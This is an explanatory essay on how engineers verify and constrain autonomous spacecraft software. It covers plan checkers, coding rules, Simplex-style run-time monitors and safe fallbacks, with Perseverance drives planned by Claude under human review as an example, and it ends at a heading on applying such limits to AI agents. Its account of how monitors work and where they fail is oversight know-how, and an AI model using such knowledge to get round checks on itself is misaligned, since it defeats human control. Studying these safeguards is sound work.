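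One test of the tool used a 252-line plan that models a driver with cruise control approaching a traffic light. The plan must never let the car enter the junction on red. It leaves three yes-or-no choices open: whether other cars merge from a ramp, whether the driver speeds up to stay ahead of them, and whether the driver then rolls to a stop instead of braking. Of the eight combinations, only the one where all three answers are yes breaks the rule. The driver accelerates past the merging traffic and takes a foot off the pedal when the light turns yellow, but leaves the cruise control on. The cruise control briefly holds the car's speed, so the driver brakes too late and the car crosses on red. The remedy is to make sure the cruise control is off before the car rolls to a stop.

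A patient tester would have found the same error by trying all eight combinations. The model is also small and coarse. It has four speeds, measures distance in whole units from 0 to 55 and counts time from 0 to 28, because the checker needs a finite number of states. Real plans can be much longer. Dowek and colleagues mention demonstrations with plans of up to 2,000 lines, and Rocha and colleagues left for future work the question of how well their tool handles such plans. The tool also didn't support arrays or PLEXIL's model of limited resources, so it couldn't handle every valid PLEXIL plan.

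The 2014 study used a different tool, Symbolic PathFinder, which replaces specific inputs with symbols and works out which inputs lead down each path through a program. This lets it treat a range of temperatures as one case. The researchers also used it to generate tests automatically. Some of their checks were bounded, meaning they searched only to a fixed depth and could miss errors beyond it.

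The *PLEXIL Overview* lists prototype rovers and habitats, drilling equipment and demonstrations for the International Space Station among the language's uses. These uses show that people can write useful plans in it, but they don't show how much checking it would save on a mission to another planet.

### Changing a plan without changing the flight software

Plans written in a separate language can change while the program that runs them stays the same. European spacecraft do this with on-board control procedures, which are scripts that operators can load, run and replace without modifying the rest of the on-board software. A program called an engine executes the scripts. A European space standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-01C, covers both the scripts and the engine. It doesn't prescribe one language with proved properties, such as PLEXIL, so how much a team can check depends on the language its project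 chooses.

Engineers can change a script without retesting the engine that runs it, just as they can change a reasoning engine's models without retesting the reasoning engine. This works only if the script's engine limits the damage a bad script can do, for instance by capping its processor time and memory and refusing commands the script has no permission to send. A script may still send permitted commands in a harmful order.

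The Remote Agent project shows how much retesting can matter. As the flight approached, a board reviewed every proposed change to the code and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Nayak and colleagues explain that each fix would have required another round of testing. After the deadlock, the team prepared both a patch and a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. Deep Space 1's managers accepted the scenario within days but refused the patch because it hadn't had enough testing, so the Remote Agent flew again with the fault still in its code.

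But new instructions can cause problems in code that hasn't changed. Two months before the flight, the team had to compress a six-day scenario into two days. The shorter schedule had little slack, and the planner, which had worked well before, sometimes ran out of time while searching. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid the worst combinations, identified 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests around them, which revealed two more bugs. A team that separates plans from code can skip many tests of the code, but it still has to check whether a new plan will run the code under untested conditions.

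### Restricting the code underneath

The executive or engine is usually an ordinary program in a general-purpose language, so the limits on plans don't apply to it. JPL addresses this with a coding standard for flight software written in C. Its engineers included a rule only if it addressed a kind of mistake that had harmed earlier missions and a tool could check whether programmers followed it. Mission-critical code has to follow 31 such rules, three of which remove features that make programs hard to analyse.

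Every loop must have an upper limit on its number of passes that a tool can work out without running the program. If each pass takes at most two microseconds and the loop makes at most 500 passes, the loop takes no more than a millisecond. Without a limit, a search through a damaged list might never end. The standard exempts the main loop of a task, which is supposed to run for as long as the task does.

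Functions must not call themselves, directly or through other functions. Each call needs some memory until it returns. If the longest chain of calls has three functions that need 200, 300 and 100 bytes, it never uses more than 600 bytes. A function that could call itself might use any amount, depending on its data.

Programs must not request more memory after they start up. Engineers then know the total before the mission begins, and the software can't fail months later by gradually running out of memory. The Remote Agent, which worked differently, had an allocation of 32 megabytes. Its use peaked at about 29 in testing, which was reassuring but couldn't establish a maximum.

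None of these three rules would have prevented the Remote Agent's deadlock, because the order of the two threads' steps allowed them to go to sleep at the wrong moment. Curiosity's software, which JPL wrote to this standard, runs about 120 tasks in parallel, so its developers also used SPIN on several critical parts. These included the file system and the procedure that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control. The developers found errors they could correct before launch.

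## Checking each plan against rules before it runs

Engineers can also leave the planner's search unrestricted and check each plan it produces. A separate program, the plan checker, compares the finished plan with the flight rules, and the spacecraft runs the plan only if it breaks none of them.

### Why one plan is cheap to check

Suppose a plan has 20 activities and there are ten flight rules, each about two activities at a time, such as "never turn the spacecraft while the camera cover is open". Twenty activities form 190 pairs, so the checker makes 190 × 10 = 1,900 comparisons, regardless of how the planner found the plan. Even a slow flight computer can do this in a moment. A plan with 40 activities would need 7,800 comparisons.

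Testing the planner itself means covering every goal and every starting state. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes that planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as when the plan starts, whether the camera works and how long a turn takes. The testers tried between two and ten values of each. Even these values allow about 30 billion combinations, although operating rules exclude some.

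The checker can also use a more expressive language than the planner. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, point out that a planner has to search, so its designers allow only the kinds of constraint that the search can handle. A checker only runs queries on one fixed set of data. On the Remote Agent project, engineers sometimes had to break an obvious rule into several constraints that the planner would accept. They could still write the original rule as a single query, which the checker used to test whether plans built from those constraints obeyed the rule.

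The planner still needs testing even when a checker reviews its plans. A plan with no activities breaks none of the ten rules, so the team needs a separate check that a plan achieves its goals. The checker also can't help if the planner runs out of time and produces no plan.

### Turning a flight rule into a check

The Earth Observing One satellite (EO-1), which flew the Autonomous Sciencecraft, has an instrument called Hyperion that overheats if it stays on for more than 19 minutes. The satellite must also not turn while an instrument cover is open, because the turn could expose the instrument to the Sun. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, list both constraints. A checker needs them in a form that leaves nothing to judgement:

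- For every command that turns Hyperion on at time *t*, there is a command that turns it off at some time *u*, where *t* < *u* ≤ *t* + 19 minutes.
- For every turn and every period with the cover open, one ends before the other begins.

Suppose a plan switches Hyperion on at 10:00 and off at 10:17, opens the cover from 10:02 to 10:15, and turns the satellite from 10:14 to 10:20. The plan satisfies the first rule with two minutes to spare but breaks the second, because the turn begins a minute before the cover closes.

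Writing a rule this precisely raises questions that are easy to miss in the English version. If the plan ends at 10:10 with Hyperion still on, the instrument hasn't overheated, but the next plan must switch it off by 10:19. The Remote Agent's checker reported such cases separately and listed what the next plan still had to do. It also reported separately any rules that a plan satisfied only because the relevant activity never occurred. A plan that never switches Hyperion on obeys the 19-minute rule, but it is no evidence that the planner handles the rule correctly.

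Sometimes the checker lacks the information to decide whether a plan follows the rules. *Command Errors*, a guide to checking files of spacecraft commands, recommends a third result for these cases, besides pass and fail, so that another part of the ground system can follow up. On board, where nobody can follow up, the software should treat that result as a failure.

The team also has to decide what happens to a rejected plan. The safest response is to discard it and wait. The Remote Agent's executive put the spacecraft in an idle state before requesting a plan, and the spacecraft could stay there indefinitely without harm, so a missing plan only caused a delay. The software could instead ask the planner for another plan, but a deterministic planner will return the same one unless the request changes, and the team has to limit the number of attempts. Deleting the activity that broke the rule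 is riskier. In the example, deleting the turn solves the problem, but deleting the command that closes the cover would leave the cover open for the rest of the turn. The checker therefore has to check the edited plan again from the beginning.

### How engineers tested the Remote Agent's planner

Nobody on Earth could review the Remote Agent's plans before they ran, so the team used its checkers to test the planner before the flight. Smith and colleagues thought it might be possible to prove that the planner's model always led to correct plans for some requirements, but that doing so in general was almost certainly infeasible.

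The tests came in two sets. In the "all-pairs" set, every value of every parameter appeared at least once with every value of every other parameter, except for impossible combinations. This takes few tests because each one covers many pairs. With *k* parameters of *v* values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to (*v*/2) log<sub>2</sub> *k*, so doubling the number of parameters adds only a fixed number of tests. But each test differed from the normal scenario in several ways, which made failures hard to explain. The "all-values" set therefore changed one value at a time from a scenario known to work.

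The sets had 126 and 119 tests, and 22 more exercised the planner's interfaces. Smith and colleagues also give a total of 289, which doesn't match. A round of testing took five to six working weeks, but running the tests and checkers took only about half a day of that. People spent three weeks updating and debugging the tests, mostly because the planner's model and inputs kept changing, and a week and a half reviewing results. The checkers could detect that a plan had broken a requirement, but a person still had to work out why.

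| Kind of bug | Found by changing one value | Added by testing pairs | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two test sets found 88 per cent of the known bugs in the first two rows, but only half of the interface and engine bugs. One bug they missed depended on the combination of how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next navigation images were due, and how long the turn between them lasted. Engineers found it by luck while assembling the system. Even a perfect plan checker would have left many bugs to fix, since only 51 of the 193 are listed as incorrect plans, although some interface and engine bugs may have led to incorrect plans too.

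The team kept its tests close to the scenario it expected to fly, which made the late change from six days to two very risky. Analysis of the new scenario showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at 0.5 per cent of possible start times. The planner had no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of its reliability.

#### Deriving the checks from the planner's model

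The planner's model contained more than 200 constraints on timing. One required the ion engine to thrust directly before and directly after every idle period. Feather wrote a program that translated such constraints into database queries. For this constraint, one query checked that a period of thrust started at exactly the moment each idle period ended, and a matching query checked that another ended at exactly the moment the idle period started. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. When the planner's engineers changed the constraints, they ran the translator again, and it needed a correction only once.

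Feather and Smith had to debug the checker as well as the planner. When the checker reported many violations at once, the usual cause was that Feather, who was not a planning expert, had misunderstood some detail of the planner's language. Real errors in the plans were rare. Violations that the checker missed were harder to notice, so he planted errors in good plans to see whether it caught them. He also used the reasons that the planner recorded for each activity to see whether both programs had applied the same constraints to a plan, since a mismatch meant that one of them was wrong.

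### Errors that a checker shares with the planner

A checker derived from the planner's model has the same weakness as a simulator built from Livingstone's model. It can show that the planner broke its constraints, but not that a constraint is wrong. If the camera's warm-up time is five minutes in the model but fifteen in reality, the checker will approve a plan to take a picture after five. Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself", so they wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic and had spacecraft experts review English translations of them. They note that this could still fail if the requirements were incomplete or the English didn't match the logic.

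The EO-1 team also generated checks from its planner's model. Cichy and colleagues print one for calibrating the Hyperion instrument. Their text says the instrument's cover must be open, but the printed model and the check generated from it both require it to be closed. This may only be a slip in the example, but a generated check would copy a real mistake in the model in the same way.

The generated checks were still useful because the satellite's condition might have changed since the planner made its predictions. Just before each activity, the executive compared the model's requirements with the satellite's actual condition.

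For testing, the EO-1 team built a more independent checker, called the safety monitor, whose developers did not know the planner's or the executive's model. It read the commands that the software issued and tracked them with small state machines, one kind for each safety constraint. It could therefore catch an error that both models contained. But its constraints came from the same safety review as the models' constraints, so all three would miss a hazard that the reviewers had overlooked.

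| Check | What it has in common with the planner | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent constraints translated into queries | The whole model | Plans that break the model's constraints | Wrong or missing constraints |
| Remote Agent requirements reviewed by experts | Possibly the same misunderstandings | Plans that follow a faulty model | Requirements nobody wrote down |
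| EO-1 checks generated for the executive | The constraints, but not the predictions | Conditions that changed after planning | Wrong or missing constraints |
| EO-1 safety monitor | The list of hazards | Errors in the planner's and executive's models | Hazards the review overlooked |

A team that wants an independent checker should have different people build it from different sources, such as the hardware manufacturer's limits or records of past faults. Using a different programming language does little on its own, because two programs can contain the same mistaken rule.

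### Layered checks on EO-1

For example, EO-1's layers worked together to keep instruments from overheating. Operators checked that every "on" command had an "off" command soon enough after it. The planner treated the two commands as parts of one activity with a maximum length. The executive timed the instrument and switched it off if it stayed on too long, and the basic flight software could shut it down as a last resort.

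The team needed these layers because it couldn't test every case. Cichy and colleagues count 2<sup>36</sup> test cases, or over 68 billion, even with just two values for each parameter, and a test took a few hours on average. The team instead varied conditions around a normal scenario and simulated more than six years of operations in six months.

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes how the layers worked in flight. On 1 April 2004, a timekeeping bug in the flight software made the executive record an image-processing step as failed. The planner had already committed to the next step, which depended on that result, and could no longer withdraw it, so the executive blocked it. The alarm was false because the processing had succeeded, but the check responded correctly given the available information.

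On 15 July 2004, a faulty rule stopped the satellite from sending its images to Earth. The executive's model required correct voltage and current readings from the radio before the executive could switch it on, but those readings were valid only once the radio was on. Operators had to start the transmission themselves. Another rule prevented the executive from clearing the recorder until the transmission had succeeded, so the images survived. Testing had missed the error because the test equipment had no radio and the simulator always supplied readings for a radio that was on. Tran and colleagues say that errors in the models were the most common kind of anomaly in flight.

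### Two Perseverance drives planned by an AI model

For the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL used a plan from a much less predictable source, Anthropic's AI model Claude, which can interpret images as well as text. Engineers gave Claude the job of choosing the route, which human drivers normally do by studying images of the terrain and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. The rover's on-board planner decides when activities such as drives take place.

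According to NASA, the model analysed high-resolution pictures from a Mars orbiter and data on the slope of the ground, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised its own waypoints and revised them. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for earlier Mars rovers. R&D World reports that human drivers use the same commands.

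JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover that the mission uses every day. The simulation tracked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, such as positions and other readings. It checked that the commands were compatible with the flight software and predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the route.

People also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In the one Anthropic describes, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. These showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. NASA's statement that the AI created the route without input from human route planners therefore applies only to the draft.

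The change matters because sand can end a mission. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The change also shows the value of a checker that has information the planner lacks. Claude could have reviewed its waypoints many more times without learning what the ground-level pictures showed, and a simulation based only on the orbital data would have missed it too.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude chose the general route as a series of waypoints, and people corrected it. AutoNav, an older navigation system on the rover, steered between waypoints. It examined the ground ahead and could go around obstacles. AutoNav needs waypoints because it can only examine the ground from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead.

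Two successful drives don't establish a failure rate. If every drive planned this way had a 78 per cent chance of failing, two in a row would still succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The successes also reflect the whole process, including the checks by the simulation and the drivers, so they don't show how often Claude proposes an unsafe route. To estimate that, JPL would have to count the proposals that the simulation or the drivers rejected or corrected, and compare them with routes that people drafted. NASA and Anthropic published no such count. JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve the time needed to plan a route, but they base this on very little use.

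Still, the drives show that JPL could use a planner that nobody had verified, partly because its plans were in a restricted language that JPL already knew how to simulate and review. If Claude had written a general-purpose program to run on the rover, the engineers would have had to check arbitrary code, which is much harder.

### Monitoring the plan while it runs

A plan checker relies on predictions. It may approve a turn that ends at 10:14, a minute before a cover opens, but the turn may take two minutes longer than expected. In *A Robust Compositional Architecture for Autonomous Systems*, Brat, Denney and colleagues propose checking each plan before it runs and having the executive monitor whether the assumptions behind it still hold. If they don't, the executive recovers or asks for a new plan. The team tried this design on a simulated rover.

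A run-time monitor is a separate program that watches a system while it runs and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential way to use one, the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008), Sha's doctoral student, explains that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

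At each step, the complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts where that command could take the system. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

Let *R* be a set of safe states from which the simple controller can always keep the system inside *R*. The system starts in *R*. The monitor accepts a command only if every state that could follow is also in *R*, and when it refuses one, the simple controller keeps the system in *R*. So the system never leaves *R*. This holds however the complex controller chooses its commands, so engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the mechanism that switches between them. But the proof depends on predicting the possible states correctly, so *R* has to allow for wind, worn parts and inaccurate sensors.

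Slides on Sha's paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the Boeing 777 airliner as an example. Its flight control system has a sophisticated new controller and, to protect against software design errors, a second one based on the older Boeing 747. It also has three parallel control channels, each with three different processors to protect against hardware faults.

Some monitors change a command instead of handing over control. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes one for satellites whose controllers were trained by trial and error. The monitor modifies any command that falls outside the mission's limits and lets the rest through. A human operator can set those limits and choose which trained controller to use.

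#### A test on small aircraft

In *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues present ICAROUS-2, a NASA system of this kind for small unmanned aircraft. Its monitors check for conflicts with no-fly zones, other aircraft and the planned flight path. They can report the time left before a violation and before the point of no return, and the no-fly-zone monitor also gives a safe position to recover to. When a monitor detects a conflict, a decision program written in PLEXIL ignores the mission software's commands until the aircraft has resolved it. The developers had formally verified most of the core algorithms with a theorem prover.

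In one test at NASA's Langley Research Center, the team deliberately planned a route through two road intersections marked as no-fly zones. ICAROUS detected both conflicts and flew the aircraft around the zones. Such flights show that the parts work together in the situations tested. The proofs cover the algorithms under stated assumptions about the aircraft and its surroundings.

### Conditions a run-time monitor needs

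The monitor has to be able to detect the boundary between safe and unsafe. A no-fly zone is easy to check because the monitor can compare the aircraft's position with a polygon on a map. A rover's tilt is also easy to measure, but soft sand is harder to detect because it can look like firm ground until the wheels start to sink. A monitor protects only against the dangers on its list. ICAROUS had no monitor for a failing battery when Balachandran and colleagues described it, and they noted that each new monitor would need a suitable response.

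The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a drone flies towards a fence at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to detect the danger and switch to the fallback, the drone needs 15 metres in all at constant speed. But the complex controller is still in charge during that half-second and might accelerate. If it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, the drone reaches 12.5 metres per second and needs 21.25 metres in all. The limit must allow for that worst case, so the monitor will sometimes intervene when the complex controller was about to brake anyway. Slower switching or less certain measurements move the limit further from the fence and leave less room for useful work.

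Finally, the system needs a fallback that is safe in every respect. Balachandran and colleagues warn that a simple evasive manoeuvre that prevents one kind of violation may not resolve another that occurs at the same time. For example, a drone that swerves away from another aircraft could enter a no-fly zone. The designers then have to prioritise some rules over others or verify a fallback that accounts for all of them.

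A spacecraft cruising between planets can usually fall back on an idle state that keeps its power and temperature stable, but a lander descending towards Mars can't stop and wait. Engineers therefore need a simple controller that can complete the landing from any state the complex one may reach. If they can't build it, they have to verify the complex controller or leave it out of the landing.

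## What capability the limits cost

Limits on an autonomous system also reduce what it can achieve. This loss is harder to count than tests or bugs because most of it is things that never happened, such as a picture that a rover had time to take but didn't. Engineers need to measure four kinds of loss separately, because reducing one often increases another.

### Four losses and how to measure them

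A restricted language may be unable to express some tasks. To find them, engineers can collect the tasks that people did before the restriction and try to write each one in the new language. Waldram describes a JPL working group that did something similar before Perseverance's planner took over. The group reviewed what operators did with fixed command sequences and listed whatever they could not do with the planner. If important gaps had remained, JPL would have had to maintain both ways of operating the rover, with extra training and a higher risk of wrong commands. A review of past tasks can't cover tasks that nobody has attempted yet.

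Rules can also reject actions that would have been safe. Operators must plan drives so that the predicted battery charge stays at or above 40 per cent, but Waldram says the model they use on Earth predicts lower charges than the rover reaches. If it predicts 38 per cent for a drive that would leave 45, the rule rejects a safe drive. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by running rejected plans in a more accurate simulation. Counting only these mistaken rejections would always favour the loosest rule, so engineers should also count the unsafe plans that a looser rule would accept.

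Sometimes the system does the work less well than it could. Suppose activity A fits in slot 1 or slot 2, and activity B fits only in slot 1. A greedy planner like Perseverance's, which never revises a choice, puts A in slot 1 and drops B. A planner that could backtrack by one step would move A to slot 2 and keep both. To measure this loss over a mission, engineers can plan the same realistic days with both planners and compare the schedules. The size of the loss depends mainly on how often such conflicts arise.

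Finally, limits can create work for people. In the example, an operator who noticed the conflict could rank B above A, and the greedy planner would then schedule both. Moffi and colleagues report about 25 rescheduling runs on the ground in each planning cycle, so some of the searching that the rover doesn't do probably happens on Earth. Perseverance's team averages 6.5 hours of planning, compared with a goal of five, but those hours are hard to attribute to a particular limit because the team would need many of them with any planner. Training for the new system is easier to attribute. More than 150 people took part in over ten hours of sessions, or about 1,500 hours of work if they all attended everything.

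### What a few alternatives recovered

JPL studied how much capability a greedy planner could recover without full backtracking. *Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) describes a way for operators to offer several versions of the same activity. For example, a camera can take a small mosaic of images in 100 seconds, a medium one in 200 or a large one in 400. The planner must schedule exactly one, and it should choose the largest that leaves room for every other required activity. But a greedy planner has to choose before it has tried to place all the others.

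One solution is to reserve energy in advance. Before the plan goes to Mars, software on Earth calculates how much charge the remaining required activities will use. Suppose they will use 20 per cent of the battery and the next plan has to start with 50 per cent. The rover's planner may then choose a larger mosaic only if the battery would still have 70 per cent afterwards. The software also simulates many possible days and raises this threshold if a larger mosaic prevents a required activity in any of them. Most of the computing therefore happens on Earth, and the rover only compares its predicted charge with the threshold.

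The method also reserves time. A larger mosaic has to finish by the time the small one would have. If the small one was due to run from 11:58:20 to noon, the large one must start by 11:53:20, so earlier activities usually have to finish ahead of schedule.

Another solution is to run the scheduler several times. The planner keeps the small mosaic in the schedule until about 15 minutes before it is due, then builds a new schedule with the large one. If a required activity no longer fits, the planner tries the medium mosaic, and if that fails too, it goes back to the small one. This takes at most three runs, or about 18 seconds at the six-second average that JPL later measured on Mars and 90 seconds at JPL's limit of 30 seconds per run. Trying every combination for five activities with three versions each would take 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 runs, or about 24 minutes at six seconds per run.

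Agrawal and colleagues tested these methods on eight typical kinds of day, each with 20 to 40 activities. They made ten variants of each day and simulated each variant 20 times with different activity durations. A planner that always chose the largest version lost a required activity about once every four sols, and one that always chose the medium version lost one about every 14. An earlier study had put the normal rate of such losses at about one every 90 sols. Reserving energy and repeating the scheduling run each kept every required activity. These two methods also came closest to an imaginary scheduler that knew in advance how long everything would take, whose performance is an upper limit for any method.

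The tests also show that a cautious rule can reject safe choices. A simpler version of the energy reservation, which checked the battery at one fixed time of day, allowed far fewer large mosaics. When the battery started the day above 80 per cent of its maximum, extra charge made the results worse. A nearly full battery couldn't store the energy that the rover saved when activities finished early, so the charge could still fall below the required level at the fixed time. But when the researchers relaxed the time limit by scheduling the small mosaic as late as possible, the planner lost a required activity every 10 to 25 sols.

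In these simulations, no activity took longer than predicted, and each day offered only one choice between versions, so the methods might do less well on Mars. JPL (2022) listed such choices among the planner's features, but this is one of the features JPL left switched off, so JPL never found out how well the methods would work there.

### What fixed command sequences cost Curiosity

The margins in a fixed sequence must be large because many durations are hard to predict and the rover needs instructions for a day or more at a time, as Rabideau and Benowitz explain in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (2017). If operators allow 100 minutes for a drive that takes 72, the rover waits 28 minutes before it begins the next activity. Waiting also drains the battery, because the rover uses energy whenever it is awake.

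Parjan and Gaines cite a case study of several of Curiosity's science campaigns in which activities used, on average, 28 per cent less than the resources operators had set aside for them. Agrawal and colleagues describe data from the same rover in which activities finished around 30 per cent early.

The 28 per cent figure is an average across activities, regardless of their length, so it doesn't measure how much of the day Curiosity was idle or how much more science a better planner could have done. If a ten-minute activity takes five minutes and a 100-minute activity takes 94, they under-run by 50 and 6 per cent, which averages 28 per cent. But the rover has saved only 11 of 110 minutes, or 10 per cent. It can use that time only if it has something else to do, enough energy and suitable light. Some margin is also necessary, because an activity that runs long can otherwise disrupt the next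 one.

A rover can lose more time waiting for people than it loses to badly estimated durations. According to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024), researchers who studied three Curiosity campaigns classified 48 per cent of sols as "low productivity" because they contributed little to the mission's objectives. Nearly half of the sols in Perseverance's first three campaigns also did not advance the campaign. A planner that only adjusts timing can help when the rover is waiting for its battery to recharge, but it can't recover most of a sol spent waiting for scientists to choose a rock.

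### What Perseverance gained

JPL expected the planner to shorten Perseverance's main mission by about 70 sols, or about 7 per cent of the planned one and a half Martian years (roughly 1,000 sols). In simulations of two typical kinds of day, versions of the planner achieved up to 91 and 93 per cent of the greatest possible reduction in the time needed for the day's activities. These results suggest that a simple planner could recover most of the time lost to fixed sequences if it ran on the rover and could respond to what had happened.

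By late 2024, Moffi and colleagues credited the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving, about 6 per cent of the 13 kilometres that Perseverance had driven under it by January 2025. They also report that the planner switched the rover off after each of two failed attempts to collect a rock sample, on sols 942 and 947, instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the planned activity. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge, and let operators try again on the next sol without a day of recharging.

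Optional activities provide another measure. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the number of activities beyond the required ones. This count treats a short weather measurement as equal to a long drive, and operators might have fitted some of the optional activities into a fixed sequence. But so few failed to run that the rover may have had room for more. Chien considers the planner's energy savings more valuable, because they avoid recharging days and so let the mission reach its main goals sooner.

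Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a paper's finding that Perseverance's autonomous mission planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), who all worked on the planner, wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time had fallen "significantly" since 5 October 2023.

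The 10 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and how the researchers defined productivity. If they compared the rover's work before and after the switch, other changes could explain part of the difference:

- JPL introduced new planning software on Earth about six weeks before the on-board planner took over.
- Operators gained experience, although layoffs in February 2024 also caused staffing problems.
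- The rover moved to steeper ground near the crater's rim.
- Its nuclear power source produced less energy each year, which would make the planner look less effective than it was.

A simulation could avoid most of these problems. Engineers could take the activities that operators requested for a given sol and the durations and temperatures recorded on Mars, then simulate the sol once with the planner and once with fixed times. The result would still depend on how much margin the engineers assumed the operators would have added.

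A gain of about 10 per cent is plausible given JPL's other figures, although they measure different things. It is well below 28 per cent, partly because saved energy is hard to use. A full battery can't store any more, and operators still rely on a cautious energy model when they decide how much to request. A more accurate model would let them request more without any change to the planner.

Some improvements don't appear in counts of activities. SHERLOC, one of Perseverance's instruments, gives its best results within a certain temperature range. Under fixed sequences, operators often heated it for too long. Chien explains that the planner can start heating later if the instrument is warmer than expected, which can improve the measurements. But Waldram says SHERLOC tolerates flexible heating poorly because its lowest and highest allowed temperatures are close together. Flexible heating could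 therefore improve or worsen the measurements, depending on how operators restrict it.

### Losses that the averages miss

A productivity figure includes a rare fault only if one happened during the period studied. In 2005, the Opportunity rover got stuck in a sand ripple on Mars, and engineers needed 39 sols to analyse the problem and drive it out. That is less than 1 per cent of the rover's roughly 5,000 sols of operation, but 43 per cent of the 90 sols NASA originally planned. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) notes that recovering a rover from sand still requires a lot of human work, even though Perseverance has driven about 90 per cent of its route autonomously. The share of autonomous driving is therefore weak evidence of whether a rover could manage without people when something goes wrong.

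Opportunity's engineers could invent a manoeuvre, test it on Earth and write new commands. An autonomous rover with a fixed list of recovery actions might have had no suitable one. To estimate this loss of capability, a team could check which faults from earlier missions its system could have handled. The team would also have to guess how likely new kinds of fault are, because nobody has put them in the model.

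Missed scientific opportunities are even harder to count. Perseverance's AEGIS system finds rocks in camera images and selects some for a closer look, using criteria that scientists set in advance, such as size, shape or brightness. It may miss a rock that is interesting for some other reason. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) similarly notes that when a planner chooses where a rover should measure next, the value it assigns to a measurement depends on how it represents the site and what it assumes about it. For example, a planner that represents only mineral content assigns no value to an unusual texture. Scientists could estimate such losses by reviewing the images that the system passed over and counting the rocks they would have chosen, but they can't review places that the rover never photographed.

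A mission can avoid much of this loss by leaving scientific choices to people. On sol 1215, with the planner in control, Perseverance collected a sample that may contain signs of ancient microbial life. Operators had requested the sampling, and the planner scheduled it. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) describes a similar division of work for Endurance, a planned lunar rover. The rover must be able to drive autonomously, but at the time of the report NASA didn't require it to make scientific decisions.

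This division doesn't work if the spacecraft has to decide before people can answer. Suppose a lander on a distant moon has material for one more experiment and detects a faint possible sign of life. It could test the sample now or look for a better one. To write a rule for this choice, scientists would have to weigh the strength of the signal against the chance of finding something better, and they may not agree on those values in advance. Chien describes AI as central to proposed missions that would search for life on Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus. If limits on autonomy made such a mission impossible, there would be no mission to study, so the loss would not appear in a productivity study.

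### When the less capable system achieves more

The main argument for accepting these losses is that a system has to be approved and used before it can achieve anything. Suppose a limited planner adds 10 per cent to each day's work and is certain to be approved. A more capable planner that would add 25 per cent is the better choice only if its chance of approval is above 40 per cent.

Delay matters in the same way. JPL aimed to start using Perseverance's planner within 90 days of landing, but the planner took control almost 850 sols after that target. If it adds 10 per cent to a sol's work, the delay lost the equivalent of about 85 sols, more than JPL had expected the planner to save in the whole main mission. JPL paused the wider project from April 2020 to May 2022, although it began testing the on-board software in October 2021. If a better scheduling algorithm had needed even a few more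 months of testing, it would have had to add a lot to each sol's work to make up for the delay.

There is some evidence that teams build more autonomy than they use. Waldram's list of planner features that JPL left switched off also includes making the best use of limited data storage and pausing activities while the rover communicates. Moffi and colleagues say that autonomy software is rarer on spacecraft than on the ground. Their timeline, which begins in the 1990s, has only ten entries for autonomy in flight, three of them versions of AEGIS on different rovers. But the timeline covers only software that flew, so working out how often teams build autonomy that never flies would also require a list of abandoned projects.

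How long each system ran weakly supports the same argument. The Remote Agent could plan from goals and diagnose faults, but it controlled its spacecraft for only about two days. Perseverance's planner makes fewer kinds of decision and has run for more than 700 sols. However, NASA planned the Remote Agent as a short experiment, so its brief use doesn't show that reviewers rejected it.

The argument also depends on the limits making approval possible. Some may only save computing time, and removing those might not make approval less likely. Others, such as the fixed order of activities in the planner's first release, are useful at first but become unnecessary. Waldram says the restrictions in that release kept operators from making full use of the planner.

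## Applying the same limits to a general-purpose AI agent

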